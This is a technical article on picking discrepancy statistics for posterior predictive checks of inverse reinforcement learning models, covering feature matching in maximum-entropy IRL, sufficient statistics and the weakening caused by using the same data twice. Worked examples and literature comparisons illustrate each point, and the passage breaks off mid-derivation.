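# Choosing discrepancy statistics for posterior predictive checks of inverse reinforcement learning models

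## What a posterior predictive check of an inverse reinforcement learning model compares

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. These methods take a record of behaviour, such as the routes a driver took, and produce a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action. The function is chosen so that the recorded behaviour makes sense as an attempt to collect a high total. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces two motives for IRL to Ng and Russell's 2000 paper: modelling how humans and animals learn, and giving an artificial agent a reward it can pursue successfully.

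A posterior predictive check tests a fitted model by simulating many data sets from it and seeing whether the real data would look out of place among them. To judge this, the analyst computes a number, called a discrepancy statistic, in the same way from the real data and from each simulated data set. For an IRL model, the data are episodes of behaviour, and the analyst could compute a great many different statistics from them.

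### States, actions and feature counts

IRL usually starts from a Markov decision process. Gleave and Toyer (2022) define this in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a time horizon, a discount factor that shrinks later rewards, and a reward function. IRL infers the reward function instead of assuming it is known. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode.

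Take a person who walks every day from a park gate to a café. The short way crosses a lawn and takes 6 steps, 4 of them on grass. A gravel path goes round the lawn in 10 steps, none on grass. Each position in the park is a state, each step is an action, and each walk is a trajectory. Much of the IRL literature assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features, here "a step" and "a step on grass". The total of a feature over one trajectory is its feature count, so the lawn route has counts (6, 4) and the gravel route (10, 0). Ignoring discounting, the reward of a trajectory $\tau$ is

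$$R(\tau) = \theta^\top f(\tau),$$

where $f(\tau)$ holds the feature counts and $\theta$ the reward weights. If a step has weight −1 and a step on grass costs a further 0.75, the lawn route is worth −9 and the gravel route −10.

A real application has the same structure but is larger. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers on a road network with over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (transitions at intersections). They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and hard left turns.

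### Two rules from reward to behaviour

To predict behaviour from reward weights, the analyst also needs a rule for how the agent acts on them. "Always take the best route" is too strict, because a single walk round by the gravel would refute the weights above. IRL models therefore make better behaviour more probable, but not certain. The rule gives a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed behaviour for any given weights. Two likelihoods are especially common.

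Maximum-entropy IRL, the method of Ziebart and colleagues, assigns probabilities to whole trajectories:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\theta^\top f(\tau)\big)}{Z(\theta)}.$$

$Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories. With only two routes in the park, the walker crosses the lawn with probability $e^{-9}/(e^{-9}+e^{-10})$, or about 73%. The formula gives the most random distribution over trajectories that has the observed average feature counts. It applies when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, maximising the entropy of whole trajectories favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. Gleave and Toyer therefore recommend a causal version, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

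The other rule works one action at a time. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the probability of an action depend on its optimal value $Q^*(s,a,R)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally afterwards:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha\, Q^*(s,a,R)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\alpha\, Q^*(s,a',R)\big)}.$$

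This form is a softmax in which $\alpha$ represents confidence in the agent's ability to pick good actions. At $\alpha = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1.

The two rules can turn one reward function into different behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally rewarding paths from A to B, where paths 1 and 2 share their first stretch and path 3 is separate from the start. Under maximum entropy, each path has probability one third. Under the action-by-action rule, the traveller first chooses between two equally good branches, so path 3 gets 50% and paths 1 and 2 get 25% each. Suppose the three paths also have identical feature counts, and a traveller takes path 3 on 150 of 300 trips. The maximum-entropy model cannot fit this record with any choice of weights, because it always gives trajectories with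 equal feature counts equal probability. Its expected number of path 3 trips is about 100, with a standard deviation of about 8. A check of simulated behaviour therefore tests the reward and the choice rule together, and either could cause a failure.

The choice rule is the part of the model worth checking. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the IRL analyst does not know the true form of the likelihood. They object to the $Q^*$ version because it does not guarantee rational updating of beliefs about the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites evidence that inferred rewards can be highly sensitive to errors in the model of behaviour.

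With either likelihood, the analyst can choose a prior distribution over the weights and apply Bayes' rule to the observed trajectories $D$:

$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

The result is the posterior, a distribution over reward weights that gives higher probability to weights under which the observed behaviour is probable. Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with a Markov chain, a random walk through the space of reward functions that stays mostly where the posterior is high.

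### Judging the fit when nobody knows the true reward

Researchers who propose an IRL method commonly test it on artificial agents whose reward they wrote themselves. Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, then measured how far the inferred reward was from the true one and how much value the resulting policy lost under the true reward. Very different rewards can produce similar policies, so another standard measure, inverse learning error, compares value functions instead of reward functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) describes it as the difference between the value functions obtained by solving the problem with the true reward and with the learned reward. This measure still requires the true reward, which is unavailable for real people, so *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020)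 begins with simulated demonstrators.

That leaves only the behaviour to compare. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) requires the analyst to verify, before interpreting the inferred parameters, that the behaviour those parameters project is an accurate model of the behaviour people demonstrated.

Ziebart and colleagues checked their maximum-entropy model by its predictive accuracy. On taxi trips withheld from the fitting, the model's most likely route shared on average 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.38% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. This comparison ranks the models but doesn't show whether 78.79% is good enough. If drivers choose with the randomness that the model assumes, the single most likely route will miss part of many trips. The missing 21% might come from that randomness, or from a feature of the roads that drivers care about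 and the model lacks. To tell these apart, we need the score the model would get on drivers who behaved exactly as it describes, which simulation can provide.

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, observes that the posterior shows only which of the available parameter values are less bad than the others. A predictive check addresses whether the least bad values are any good.

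### The check as a procedure

For an IRL model the check runs as follows.

1. Draw one set of reward weights $\theta_j$ from the posterior.
2. Simulate a complete data set $D^{\mathrm{rep}}_j$ with those weights, with as many trajectories as the analyst observed. These are the replicated trajectories.
3. Compute the discrepancy statistic $T(D^{\mathrm{rep}}_j)$.
4. Repeat $J$ times, with a fresh draw of the weights each time.
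5. Find where the observed value $T(D)$ falls among the $J$ simulated values.

The posterior predictive p-value expresses that position as the share of replicated data sets whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one:

$$p = P\big(T(D^{\mathrm{rep}}) \ge T(D) \mid D\big) \approx \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathbf{1}\big[T(D^{\mathrm{rep}}_j) \ge T(D)\big].$$

Suppose the walker crossed the lawn on 29 of 40 days, and the analyst fixes the weight on steps at −1 and infers only the weight on grass. One posterior draw might put the grass weight at −0.8. The lawn route then has probability 69%, and a simulated set of 40 walks might contain 27 crossings. The next draw gives a slightly different weight, from which the analyst simulates another 40 walks. After a few thousand draws, the analyst plots a histogram of the simulated crossing counts and marks the observed count, 29, on it.

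A p-value indicates misfit when it is near 0, meaning that the simulations rarely reach the observed value, or near 1, meaning that they rarely fall below it. A p-value of 0.4 means that, if the model were right, a repeat of the study would have a 40% chance of giving a statistic at least as large as the observed one, not that the model has a 40% chance of being true. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, regard the p-value as a convenience and recommend plotting the observed value against the simulated ones wherever possible, because a plot also shows how large the gap is.

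Step 2 involves an unstated decision about what a "repeat of the study" would hold fixed. In an example about death rates by age, Gelman and colleagues fixed the number of insured people at each age and let only the deaths vary. In the park example, it would be natural to fix the number of walks, the gate and the café.

Step 1 accounts for uncertainty about the weights, which an analyst would leave out by simulating everything from a single best estimate. In the same death-rate example, the p-value was 16% with simulations from the best estimate and 10% with simulations from the posterior.

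*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) applies the procedure to behavioural data, though with a different kind of model. For each group of participants, the researchers took 2,000 posterior draws and simulated a full data set from each, with the original numbers of participants and trials. They compared three statistics: how often participants chose to work, how often they switched, and their mean payoff. Instead of using a p-value, they counted a statistic as reproduced if more than 97.5% of the distribution of simulated-minus-observed differences lay within ±0.05. Unlike a p-value, this criterion addresses whether a gap is too small to matter.

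### Statistics that also depend on the reward weights

The number of lawn crossings depends only on the trajectories. Other useful quantities also depend on the weights, such as the total reward the walker gave up by not always taking the better route. The analyst therefore computes this total twice for each posterior draw, once on the observed walks and once on the simulated ones, using that draw's weights both times. With the grass weight at −0.8, the lawn route is worth −9.2, and the walker gives up 0.8 on each gravel walk. The total is 8.8 for the 11 observed gravel walks and 10.4 for the 13 simulated ones. The p-value is the share of draws where the simulated total is at least as large as the observed one, so this draw counts towards it.

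Gelman and colleagues favour discrepancies that depend on the parameters because they measure the distance between the data and the model, whereas many classical statistics measure the distance between the data and the model's best fit. The two can lead to different conclusions. In their theoretical example, a linear model with 200 parameters is fitted to 250 observations, and the statistic is the sum of squared standardised errors. The sum measured from the best fit is 80, but its expected value under the model is 50 with a standard deviation of 10, which is a clear sign of misfit. The version that depends on the parameters has a reference distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 30, so the same data look unremarkable. With only 2 parameters, the two standard deviations would be almost equal. These calculations are for linear models, but they suggest that the distinction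 matters little for an IRL model with a handful of feature weights and could matter a good deal for one with a separate reward for every state.

### Origins

Irwin Guttman proposed comparing data with the posterior predictive distribution in 1967. In 1980, George Box suggested a related check that simulates from the prior instead of the posterior. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, formally defined the posterior version, arguing that Bayesian statisticians need more tools than Bayes' theorem applied to one well-chosen model. Meng (1994), in *Posterior Predictive P-Values*, studied the p-value and let the statistic depend on unknown parameters, and Gelman and colleagues extended that idea to checks of a whole model.

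Their work grew out of a problem with brain scans. Gelman was fitting an image to gamma-ray counts in 22,464 detector bins. The total misfit was about 30,000, and anything above roughly 23,000 was grounds for rejecting the model, so that case was easy. But an improved model might bring the misfit down to 22,000 or 20,000, and no standard theory gave the right basis for comparison for such a flexible model. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), Gelman recalls the idea of averaging over the posterior to get one, and Rubin's remark that this was a check of the kind in the 1984 paper.

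### The verdict depends on the statistic

Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, explain informally that a good model will generate data that looks like the observations, "filtered through a diagnostic function". (They also object that the check uses the same data for fitting and testing.) The check does not examine anything the function filters out. Gelman, answering a reader in *Understanding posterior p-values* (2013), accepts that fit therefore depends on the question, so a model may fit for one purpose and not for another.

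Kruschke regards this as a weakness and illustrates it with an example. He generated 50 data points from a curve with occasional outliers, fitted a straight line, and measured curvature with a statistic based on four of the points, the two at the ends and the two in the middle. The p-value was 0.116, too large to reject the line. Yet when he fitted a model with a curvature term and an allowance for outliers, it showed clear curvature, with an estimate of 0.231 and a 95% interval from 0.201 to 0.258. He warns that analysts can keep trying definitions of the statistic until one gives the result they want, whether that is to reject the model or to keep it. He recommends skipping the p-value and fitting the larger model, which works well once somebody has thought of that model. In IRL, a larger model could add missing features, let preferences differ between people, or correct the choice rule,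 and a well-chosen statistic can help decide which to build first.

In the park walker example, two statistics can give very different p-values on the same simulations. Suppose the 29 lawn days and 11 gravel days came in long runs, so that the walker changed route only 4 times in 40 days. The model treats each day's choice as independent, so its simulated data sets contain about 15 changes on average and almost always more than 4. The p-value for the number of changes is therefore close to 1, and the model fails the check. The p-value for the number of lawn crossings is close to one half, which was almost inevitable because the analyst chose the weight on grass to reproduce that number.

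## Statistics that the fitting procedure has already matched

The number of lawn crossings passed its check because the analyst had set the grass weight to reproduce it. Maximum-entropy IRL makes a whole family of statistics pass for the same reason, and an analyst can list them before running any simulations.

### Why the averages agree

Suppose the analyst has $n$ trajectories whose average feature counts are $\bar f$. Under maximum-entropy IRL the log-likelihood of the weights is

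$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta^\top f(\tau_i) - n\log Z(\theta) = n\big(\theta^\top \bar f - \log Z(\theta)\big).$$

To find the best weights, differentiate with respect to $\theta$. The first term gives $n\bar f$. In the second, $Z(\theta)$ is a sum of exponentials over all possible trajectories, so

$$\nabla \log Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} f(\tau)\,\frac{\exp\big(\theta^\top f(\tau)\big)}{Z(\theta)} = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\, f(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[f],$$

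which is the model's feature expectation. The whole gradient is therefore

$$\nabla \ell(\theta) = n\big(\bar f - \mathbb{E}_\theta[f]\big).$$

The gradient is zero at the maximum, so the observed and model averages are equal. This holds even if the model did not produce the data. If the walker was really following a dog, the fitted model would still reproduce the average number of steps on grass. In the park, 29 crossings in 40 walks make 2.9 steps on grass per walk, and the likelihood peaks at a grass weight of about −0.76, where the model's average is also 2.9.

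Gleave and Toyer also derive this result in the opposite direction. They require the feature expectations to agree, maximise entropy subject to that requirement, and find that the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers of the matching constraints. The requirement is useful because, if the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, a policy with the demonstrator's feature expectations earns as much true reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. But the match holds by construction, so it is no evidence that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features.

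A prior on the weights pulls the two averages slightly apart. With an independent Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance $s^2$ on each weight, the gradient of the log-posterior has an extra term, $-\theta/s^2$. Setting the total to zero gives

$$\bar f - \mathbb{E}_\theta[f] = \frac{\theta}{n s^2}.$$

With $s = 1$, the gap in the park example is about 0.02 steps on grass per walk, while the average over 40 walks has a standard deviation of about 0.28. More data make the gap even harder to see, because it shrinks as $1/n$ and the sampling noise shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$.

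This formula describes the most probable set of weights, whereas a posterior predictive check draws weights from the whole posterior. The formula also holds exactly for the whole posterior if we average $\mathbb{E}_\theta[f]$ over it and replace $\theta$ with the posterior mean, because the posterior density vanishes at infinity and so its gradient integrates to zero. The simulated averages therefore centre almost exactly on the observed one, and the p-value is near one half.

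### Fifty people at a kerb

A very bad model can pass this kind of check. Suppose fifty people wait at a kerb before crossing the road. Their waits average 10 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, and nobody crosses within the first 3 seconds. An analyst fits a maximum-entropy model whose only feature is the number of seconds waited, counting from 1. The probability of a wait of $k$ seconds is then proportional to $e^{\theta k}$. This is a geometric distribution, so after every second the person crosses with the same probability, however long they have already waited. Matching the mean of 10 seconds sets that probability to 0.1, which corresponds to a reward of $\theta \approx -0.105$ per second of waiting.

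The check on the mean wait gives a p-value near 0.5, even though the standard deviation is 9.49 seconds under the model and 2 seconds in the data. The model also gives each person a 27.1% chance ($1 - 0.9^3$) of crossing within 3 seconds. The chance that none of fifty people does so is $0.729^{50}$, or about 1 in 7 million at the fitted value. Averaging over the posterior, with a flat prior on the cost, raises this only to about 1 in 1.2 million.

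The mean is uninformative here because the likelihood depends on the fifty waits only through their total, 500 seconds. If half the people had waited 1 second and the other half 19, the analyst would have got the same posterior. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient because, once it is known, the rest of the data carry no information about the parameters. In maximum-entropy IRL, the total feature counts are sufficient for the reward weights.

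Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Rejoinder*, a reply to commentators on their work on hierarchical models, write that "a sufficient T is virtually useless for model checking", where T is the statistic. They add that any technique that gives p-values near 0.5 for an obviously wrong model is a bad technique, a criticism aimed at the posterior predictive check itself. In the kerb example, though, the problem comes mostly from the choice of statistic, since the same simulations show that the model is wrong when the analyst counts early crossings instead of averaging the waits.

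Evans, one of the commentators, had proposed holding the sufficient statistic at its observed value and testing the model against the rest of the information in the data. This is easy in the kerb example. Once the total is fixed at 500 seconds, the model makes every division among the fifty people equally probable, and only about 1 division in 120 million has everybody waiting longer than 3 seconds. Bayarri and Castellanos, however, expect the computations to be formidable in general.

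### Return and likelihood are matched too

The fitted model also matches the data's average for any weighted sum of feature counts. The most tempting one to test is the return, which is the total reward of a trajectory under the inferred weights. The average return is $\hat\theta^\top \bar f$ for the data and $\hat\theta^\top \mathbb{E}_{\hat\theta}[f]$ for the model. These are equal at the fitted weights $\hat\theta$, so the simulated walkers do as well on average as the real ones by the inferred reward. The same problem affects the earlier example of a statistic that depends on the weights, the reward that the walker gave up by not always taking the better route. For given weights, this is the best possible return minus the actual return, so its average matches whenever the average return does.

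The fit also matches the average log-likelihood, because the log-probability of a trajectory, $\theta^\top f(\tau) - \log Z(\theta)$, is linear in the feature counts. At the kerb, the observed waits have an average log-probability of −3.25, exactly what the model predicts for people who cross at random with probability 0.1 each second. Comparing this average between two models fitted to the same data is still informative, but checking it against a single model's own simulations is not. The standard deviation of the log-probabilities across people can be used as a check, and here the model fails it because the value is 0.21 in the data and 1.0 under the model.

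Some statistics are linear in the feature counts only because of the layout of the environment. In the park, mean path length is not a fair test for this reason, even though the analyst fixed the weight on steps at −1 and never fitted it. The lawn route has 6 steps, 4 of them on grass, and the gravel route has 10 steps, none on grass, so the length of a walk is always 10 minus its steps on grass. Matching the grass count therefore matches the length too. Adding a third route of 8 steps, none on grass, would break this relationship.

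### What each kind of model uses up

The reward's features therefore determine which checks are empty. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, 2015) expresses the model's feature expectation as a sum over states of each state's features times its expected number of visits. Most items in the list below follow from that expression.

| What the analyst fits | Average that the fit matches |
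|---|---|
| A weight on a feature that is 1 in some states and 0 elsewhere | Total visits to those states |
| A separate weight for every state | State visitation, and so time spent in any region |
| A separate weight for every pair of state and action | How often each action occurs in each state |
| A constant cost per step | Mean path length |
| A neural network with a linear last layer | Summed activation of each unit feeding that layer |

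A reward with more features leaves fewer averages to test. Fitting the taxi model of Ziebart and colleagues matches only 22 averages, one for each feature, so the traffic on most individual roads can still be used to test it. If they had fitted one weight per road segment, the model would have reproduced the average traffic on every road in Pittsburgh, even if it described the drivers badly.

The fit matches mean path length only if the analyst estimates the cost per step, or if length is linear in the other features, as in the park. Even then, it need not match the distribution of lengths around that mean. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) note in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier algorithms for maximum-entropy IRL handled only data sets whose trajectories all have the same length. If the simulated trajectories also have that length, a check on path length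 cannot reveal a misfit, because the observed and simulated lengths are identical.

With a neural reward, the matched statistics have no names. Gleave and Toyer show that for any reward that is smooth in its parameters, the gradient is still the observed sum of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ along a trajectory minus the model's expectation of that sum. If the network ends in a linear layer, $r(s,a) = w^\top h(s,a) + b$, the gradient of the reward with respect to $w$ is $h(s,a)$, the vector of activations entering that layer. A fully trained network therefore matches the total of each activation. Because the constant $b$ is added at every step, the network also matches mean path length when episodes vary in length. Together, these matches imply that mean return agrees too. Whether the network has matched the number of steps on grass depends on how well a linear combination of the activation totals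 approximates that count. An analyst has to measure this because the architecture doesn't reveal it.

A summary statistic that was used to fit a model can no longer serve as an independent check of that model. *Inverse reinforcement learning from summary data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2018) covers the case where the analyst never sees the trajectories. In its motivating example, an observer has to infer a commuter's scenery preferences from the duration of the commute alone. The method simulates trajectories for candidate parameter values, reduces them to the same kind of summary as the data, and favours values for which the two summaries are close.

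Kangasrääsiö and Kaski applied inverse reinforcement learning to people searching for an item in a drop-down menu of eight. Their model has three unknowns: how long the eyes rest on an item, how long it takes to select one, and the probability of remembering the menu's layout. They fitted these to the mean and standard deviation of completion time, both when the target was in the menu and when it was missing. They also report the number of saccades (jumps of the eyes), which they did not use in the fit.

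| Average per search | Model | People | Used in the fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time, target present | 980 ms | 970 ms | Yes |
| Completion time, target absent | 430 ms | 470 ms | Yes |
| Saccades, target present | 3.1 | 2.2 | No |
| Saccades, target absent | 1.4 | 1.9 | No |

The predicted completion times agree with the observed ones to within 1% and 9%. The model predicts 41% too many saccades when the target is present and 26% too few when it is absent. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski conclude that the model reproduces the general features of the data. That seems generous for the eye movements, although we cannot convert the gaps into p-values without a measure of their spread. One possible cause is the selection time, which the fit put at only 0.05 seconds. When the target is present, fewer saccades and a longer pause before selecting would give much the same completion time, so a check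 on completion time could not reveal which combination is right.

The match is also looser here than in maximum-entropy IRL. Three parameters generally cannot match four summaries exactly, so the fitted times can be slightly off, as with the 40-millisecond gap for absent targets. A large miss on a fitted summary would be evidence against the model, because it would mean that no parameter values come close.

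### When the match is not exact

The derivation above assumed that each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, causal maximum-entropy IRL learns only from the person's choices, so chance makes the observed feature counts differ from the expected ones. Gleave and Toyer note that one step of their proof fails for a finite sample, because the observed transitions may not follow the assumed probabilities exactly. They consider the error acceptable for large data sets.

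The size of the gap follows from their equations. Let $F(s)$ be the feature count that the fitted model expects from state $s$ until the end of the episode. Without discounting, the condition for maximum likelihood becomes

$$\bar f - \frac1n\sum_{i} F(s_{i,0}) = \frac1n \sum_{i}\sum_{t}\Big(F(s_{i,t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[F(s') \mid s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}\big]\Big).$$

The left side is the difference between the observed average and its expected value under the model, given the observed starting states. The right side sums the effect of chance over all transitions. For each transition, this effect is the expected value under the model given the state the person reached, minus the expected value given the action they chose but not its outcome.

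Suppose a sprinkler turns the walker back on 10% of the days when they head for the lawn, and they then go round by the gravel. The walker heads for the lawn on 30 of 40 days, and the fitted model reproduces that number, so it predicts 27 crossings. If the sprinkler turned the walker back on only one of those 30 days, they crossed 29 times, and the gap of 2 crossings is luck. When the assumed transition probabilities are right, such gaps average roughly zero, whatever the walker wants and however they choose. Their standard deviation here is about 1.6 crossings. If the sprinkler had turned the walker back on 12 of the 30 days, the gap would be 9 crossings, and the natural explanation would be that the 10% figure is wrong. So in a random environment, a failed check on a fitted feature suggests that the assumed dynamics are wrong and provides little evidence about the reward.

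The original maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. Snoswell and colleagues show that, among distributions with the observed feature expectations, it is the one closest to the environment's own dynamics, so it matches those expectations exactly even when transitions are random. It does this by reweighting chance outcomes as well as the agent's choices, as if the agent could influence both. An analyst who extracts a policy from this model and simulates it with the real transition probabilities will therefore not reproduce the match exactly.

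Discounting changes which feature counts the fitted model matches. If rewards shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step, a step on grass twenty steps into the walk counts for only about 0.12 of one at the start. Gleave and Toyer use a "discounted likelihood", which raises the probability of each action to the power $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $t$ the time step. Maximising it matches the discounted feature counts, but not necessarily the undiscounted ones. The discounted likelihood is not a proper probability distribution, so some analysts will prefer to maximise the ordinary likelihood of a discounted model. That approach generally matches neither set of counts.

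Ramachandran and Amir's rule, a softmax over optimal values, can miss the observed mean wait by a wide margin. At the kerb, with no discounting, the best action is to cross at once, because each second of waiting carries a penalty. The optimal value of waiting one more second equals the value of crossing now minus one second's penalty, since the calculation assumes that the person will cross immediately afterwards. The softmax therefore gives waiting a probability of at most one half, so the mean wait cannot exceed 2 seconds, whatever the penalty and the confidence $\alpha$. A check against the observed 10 seconds would fail. The maximum-entropy model avoids this because its value for waiting allows for the chance that the person will keep waiting. For a single choice between two routes, as in the park, the two rules coincide and the match is exact again.

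Penalties other than a Gaussian prior also leave a gap between the fitted model's average feature counts and the demonstrators'. Audiffren and colleagues penalise weights that give very different rewards to similar trajectories, and they also cap the size of the weights. Their model will in general miss the demonstrators' averages by an amount that depends on the strength of the penalty. Without any prior or cap, a match can be impossible. If the walker had crossed the lawn on all 40 days, for example, the estimated grass weight would grow without limit.

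### Using a matched statistic to find mistakes

A feature check is worth running as a test of the software. If theory guarantees that two numbers agree and they do not, the computation has gone wrong.

*Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models* (2020) uses models with the same mathematical form as maximum-entropy IRL. It compares observed statistics with those of networks simulated during estimation, but describes this as a test "only for estimation convergence, not goodness-of-fit". For convergence, it also requires each parameter's t-ratio, roughly the gap between simulated and observed averages divided by the simulated standard deviation, to be no larger than 0.3. It then tests the fit with a separate set of simulations.

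A p-value is too insensitive to show whether the optimiser has converged. Suppose the optimiser in the park example stopped at a grass weight of −0.70 instead of −0.76. The model's expected number of crossings would then be 30.7, and the p-value for the observed 29 would be about 0.8, which would not indicate a problem even though the optimiser had not finished. When the model is small enough to compute $\mathbb{E}_\theta[f]$ exactly, a better check is to compare it directly with $\bar f$. The two should agree to several decimal places, apart from any gap due to a prior or to chance.

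The comparison should also use different code from the fit. Snoswell and colleagues found that the published algorithms for maximum-entropy IRL only approximate the expected visits, which the original authors confirmed. An optimiser using such an algorithm stops when the approximate visits match the data, so a check that reuses the same routine will pass. Simulated trajectories would reveal the remaining gap between the model's exact expected visits and the data. In Snoswell and colleagues' experiments, computing the visits exactly also improved the reward estimates.

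A matched statistic can also expose a faulty simulation. Statnet's *ergm tutorial*, a guide to social network modelling software, fits a model with a single parameter, for the number of friendships, to a school network. It then runs simulations and remarks that the results, unsurprisingly, fail to capture the network's structure. But the printed output includes a warning that the software received no parameter values and used 0, which makes any two students friends with probability one half. The plots include students with as many as 85 friends. The simulations did not come from the fitted model, and checking the total number of friendships, the only quantity the fit is guaranteed to match, would have revealed the mistake.

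### How other maximum-entropy models are checked

Network researchers and neuroscientists have had to deal with the same problem, and both test their models on quantities left out of the fit.

An exponential random graph model gives a network $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\eta^\top g(y))$, where $g(y)$ holds counts such as the number of ties. Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same formula with trajectories in place of networks. *Goodness of Fit of Social Network Models* (Hunter, Goodreau and Handcock, 2008) reports that networks simulated from such a model at its maximum-likelihood estimate often look little like the observed one. Its simplest example is a school with 205 students and 203 mutual friendships. A model with one parameter, for the number of ties, makes each possible friendship equally likely, with probability 0.97%, so it reproduces the 203 friendships on average but cannot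 represent how friends cluster.

Their remedy was to compare simulated and observed networks on other structural statistics. *Actor Heterogeneity and Explained Variance in Network Models* (2022) calls these "out-of-model" and lists the three that Bayesian versions of the check use: how many ties each person has, how many steps separate each pair of people, and how many friends two friends have in common. *A General Marked Point Process Framework For Self-Exciting Network Evolution* (2025) checks the same three statistics with 100 simulated networks and finds that its model produces too few people with only one to three ties.

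*A model of inter-organizational network formation* (2021) uses the model closest to IRL in this literature. It infers the payoffs that organisations get from links with one another, then simulates networks using 1,000 parameter vectors drawn from the posterior. Its tests emphasise statistics that arise from the organisations' choices but are "not included in the payoffs". The equivalent in IRL would be an aspect of behaviour that depends on the reward but is not one of its features.

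The network software does report the fitted statistics alongside the others. In another Statnet example, on marriages among 16 Florentine families, the two fitted statistics have p-values of 1.0 and 0.9. These p-values are two-sided, so a value near 1 means close agreement. R Documentation's manual page *gof {ergm}* describes this default output as both an overall validity check and a reminder of how much the estimates vary.

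Neuroscientists use maximum-entropy models to describe which cells in a population are active together. They fit the average activity of each cell and the correlation between each pair, then use the model to predict other statistics of the activity. *Spin glass models for a network of real neurons* (2009) fitted 820 such quantities for 40 neurons and used the model to predict about 10,000 correlations among triplets of cells. This was a demanding test because the fit used none of the triplet correlations. The predictions followed the data well but overestimated the large correlations by about 7% on average.

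The fitting procedure may match fewer statistics than it first appears to. *Searching for collective behavior in a small brain* (2018) fitted only the probability that two neurons are in the same state. That probability is a sum of several entries in the table of their joint states, so the individual entries could still be used as a test. Similarly, an IRL model with one weight for grass matches the total number of steps on grass, but which lawns people cross can still be used as a test.

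A failed check often suggests what to add to the model, but once that is added, the statistic that failed can no longer test the model. In *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (2013), the pairwise model predicted the number of cells firing at once well for 10 neurons, but much less well for 100. The researchers added a term for that number, so the extended model matches it by construction. An analyst at the kerb could similarly add the square of the waiting time as a second feature. The model would then match the standard deviation of 2 seconds as well as the mean, and it would predict that only about 0.03 out of fifty people cross within 3 seconds. The spread of the waits would no longer test the model, so the analyst would need another statistic, such as how lopsided the waits are around their mean.

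## How using the same data twice weakens a check

Fitting the kerb model does not guarantee that it matches the share of people who cross within 3 seconds, so a check on that share can fail. But the check is weaker than it looks, because the analyst inferred the penalty for waiting from the same waits that the check uses.

### The data pull the model towards themselves

Suppose the kerb model is true and everyone crosses with probability 0.1 each second. Of fifty people, about 13.6 should then cross within 3 seconds, but in one sample 20 do by luck. A sample with many quick crossers usually also has a short mean wait, here about 8.6 seconds instead of 10. The analyst doesn't know the true probability, fits the model to that mean, and gets 0.117 per second. The fitted model predicts 15.5 quick crossers. The analyst therefore sees a gap of 4.5 people instead of the true 6.4, because fitting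 the model to the same sample removed about 30% of the gap.

The simulated counts also vary more than counts from one known model would, because each replicated data set comes from a different posterior draw of the cost of waiting. The check therefore compares a gap that is too small with a spread that is too wide. The fit absorbs part of the gap even when it comes from a real fault in the model rather than chance.

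Meng proved a general version of this in 1994. If the weights come from the prior and the data from the model, the posterior predictive p-value averages one half but varies less than a uniform variable. The p-value would be uniform if the weights were known, but the analyst averages it over the posterior, and averaging reduces its variation. The result allows unusual cases in which a p-value below 0.05 occurs as often as 10% of the time. But a 5% test will usually reject a correct model less than 5% of the time, as Zafar and Nicholls (2024) point out in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*.

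Plotting the simulated values instead of computing a p-value doesn't avoid the problem. Li and Huggins (2022) note in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* that a graphical check is also suspect, because the viewer compares the same shrunken gap and inflated spread.

### How much a given statistic loses

The loss depends on how closely the statistic follows the features in the reward. Let $t(\tau)$ be the statistic's value on one trajectory, such as 1 if the person crosses within 3 seconds and 0 otherwise, and let $T$ be its average over $n$ trajectories. Under the model, $t$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Its R-squared with the fitted features is the share of that variance that a linear regression on the feature counts explains:

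$$R^2 = \frac{c^\top V^{-1} c}{\sigma^2},$$

where $V$ is the covariance matrix of the feature counts and $c$ holds the covariance of each count with $t$.

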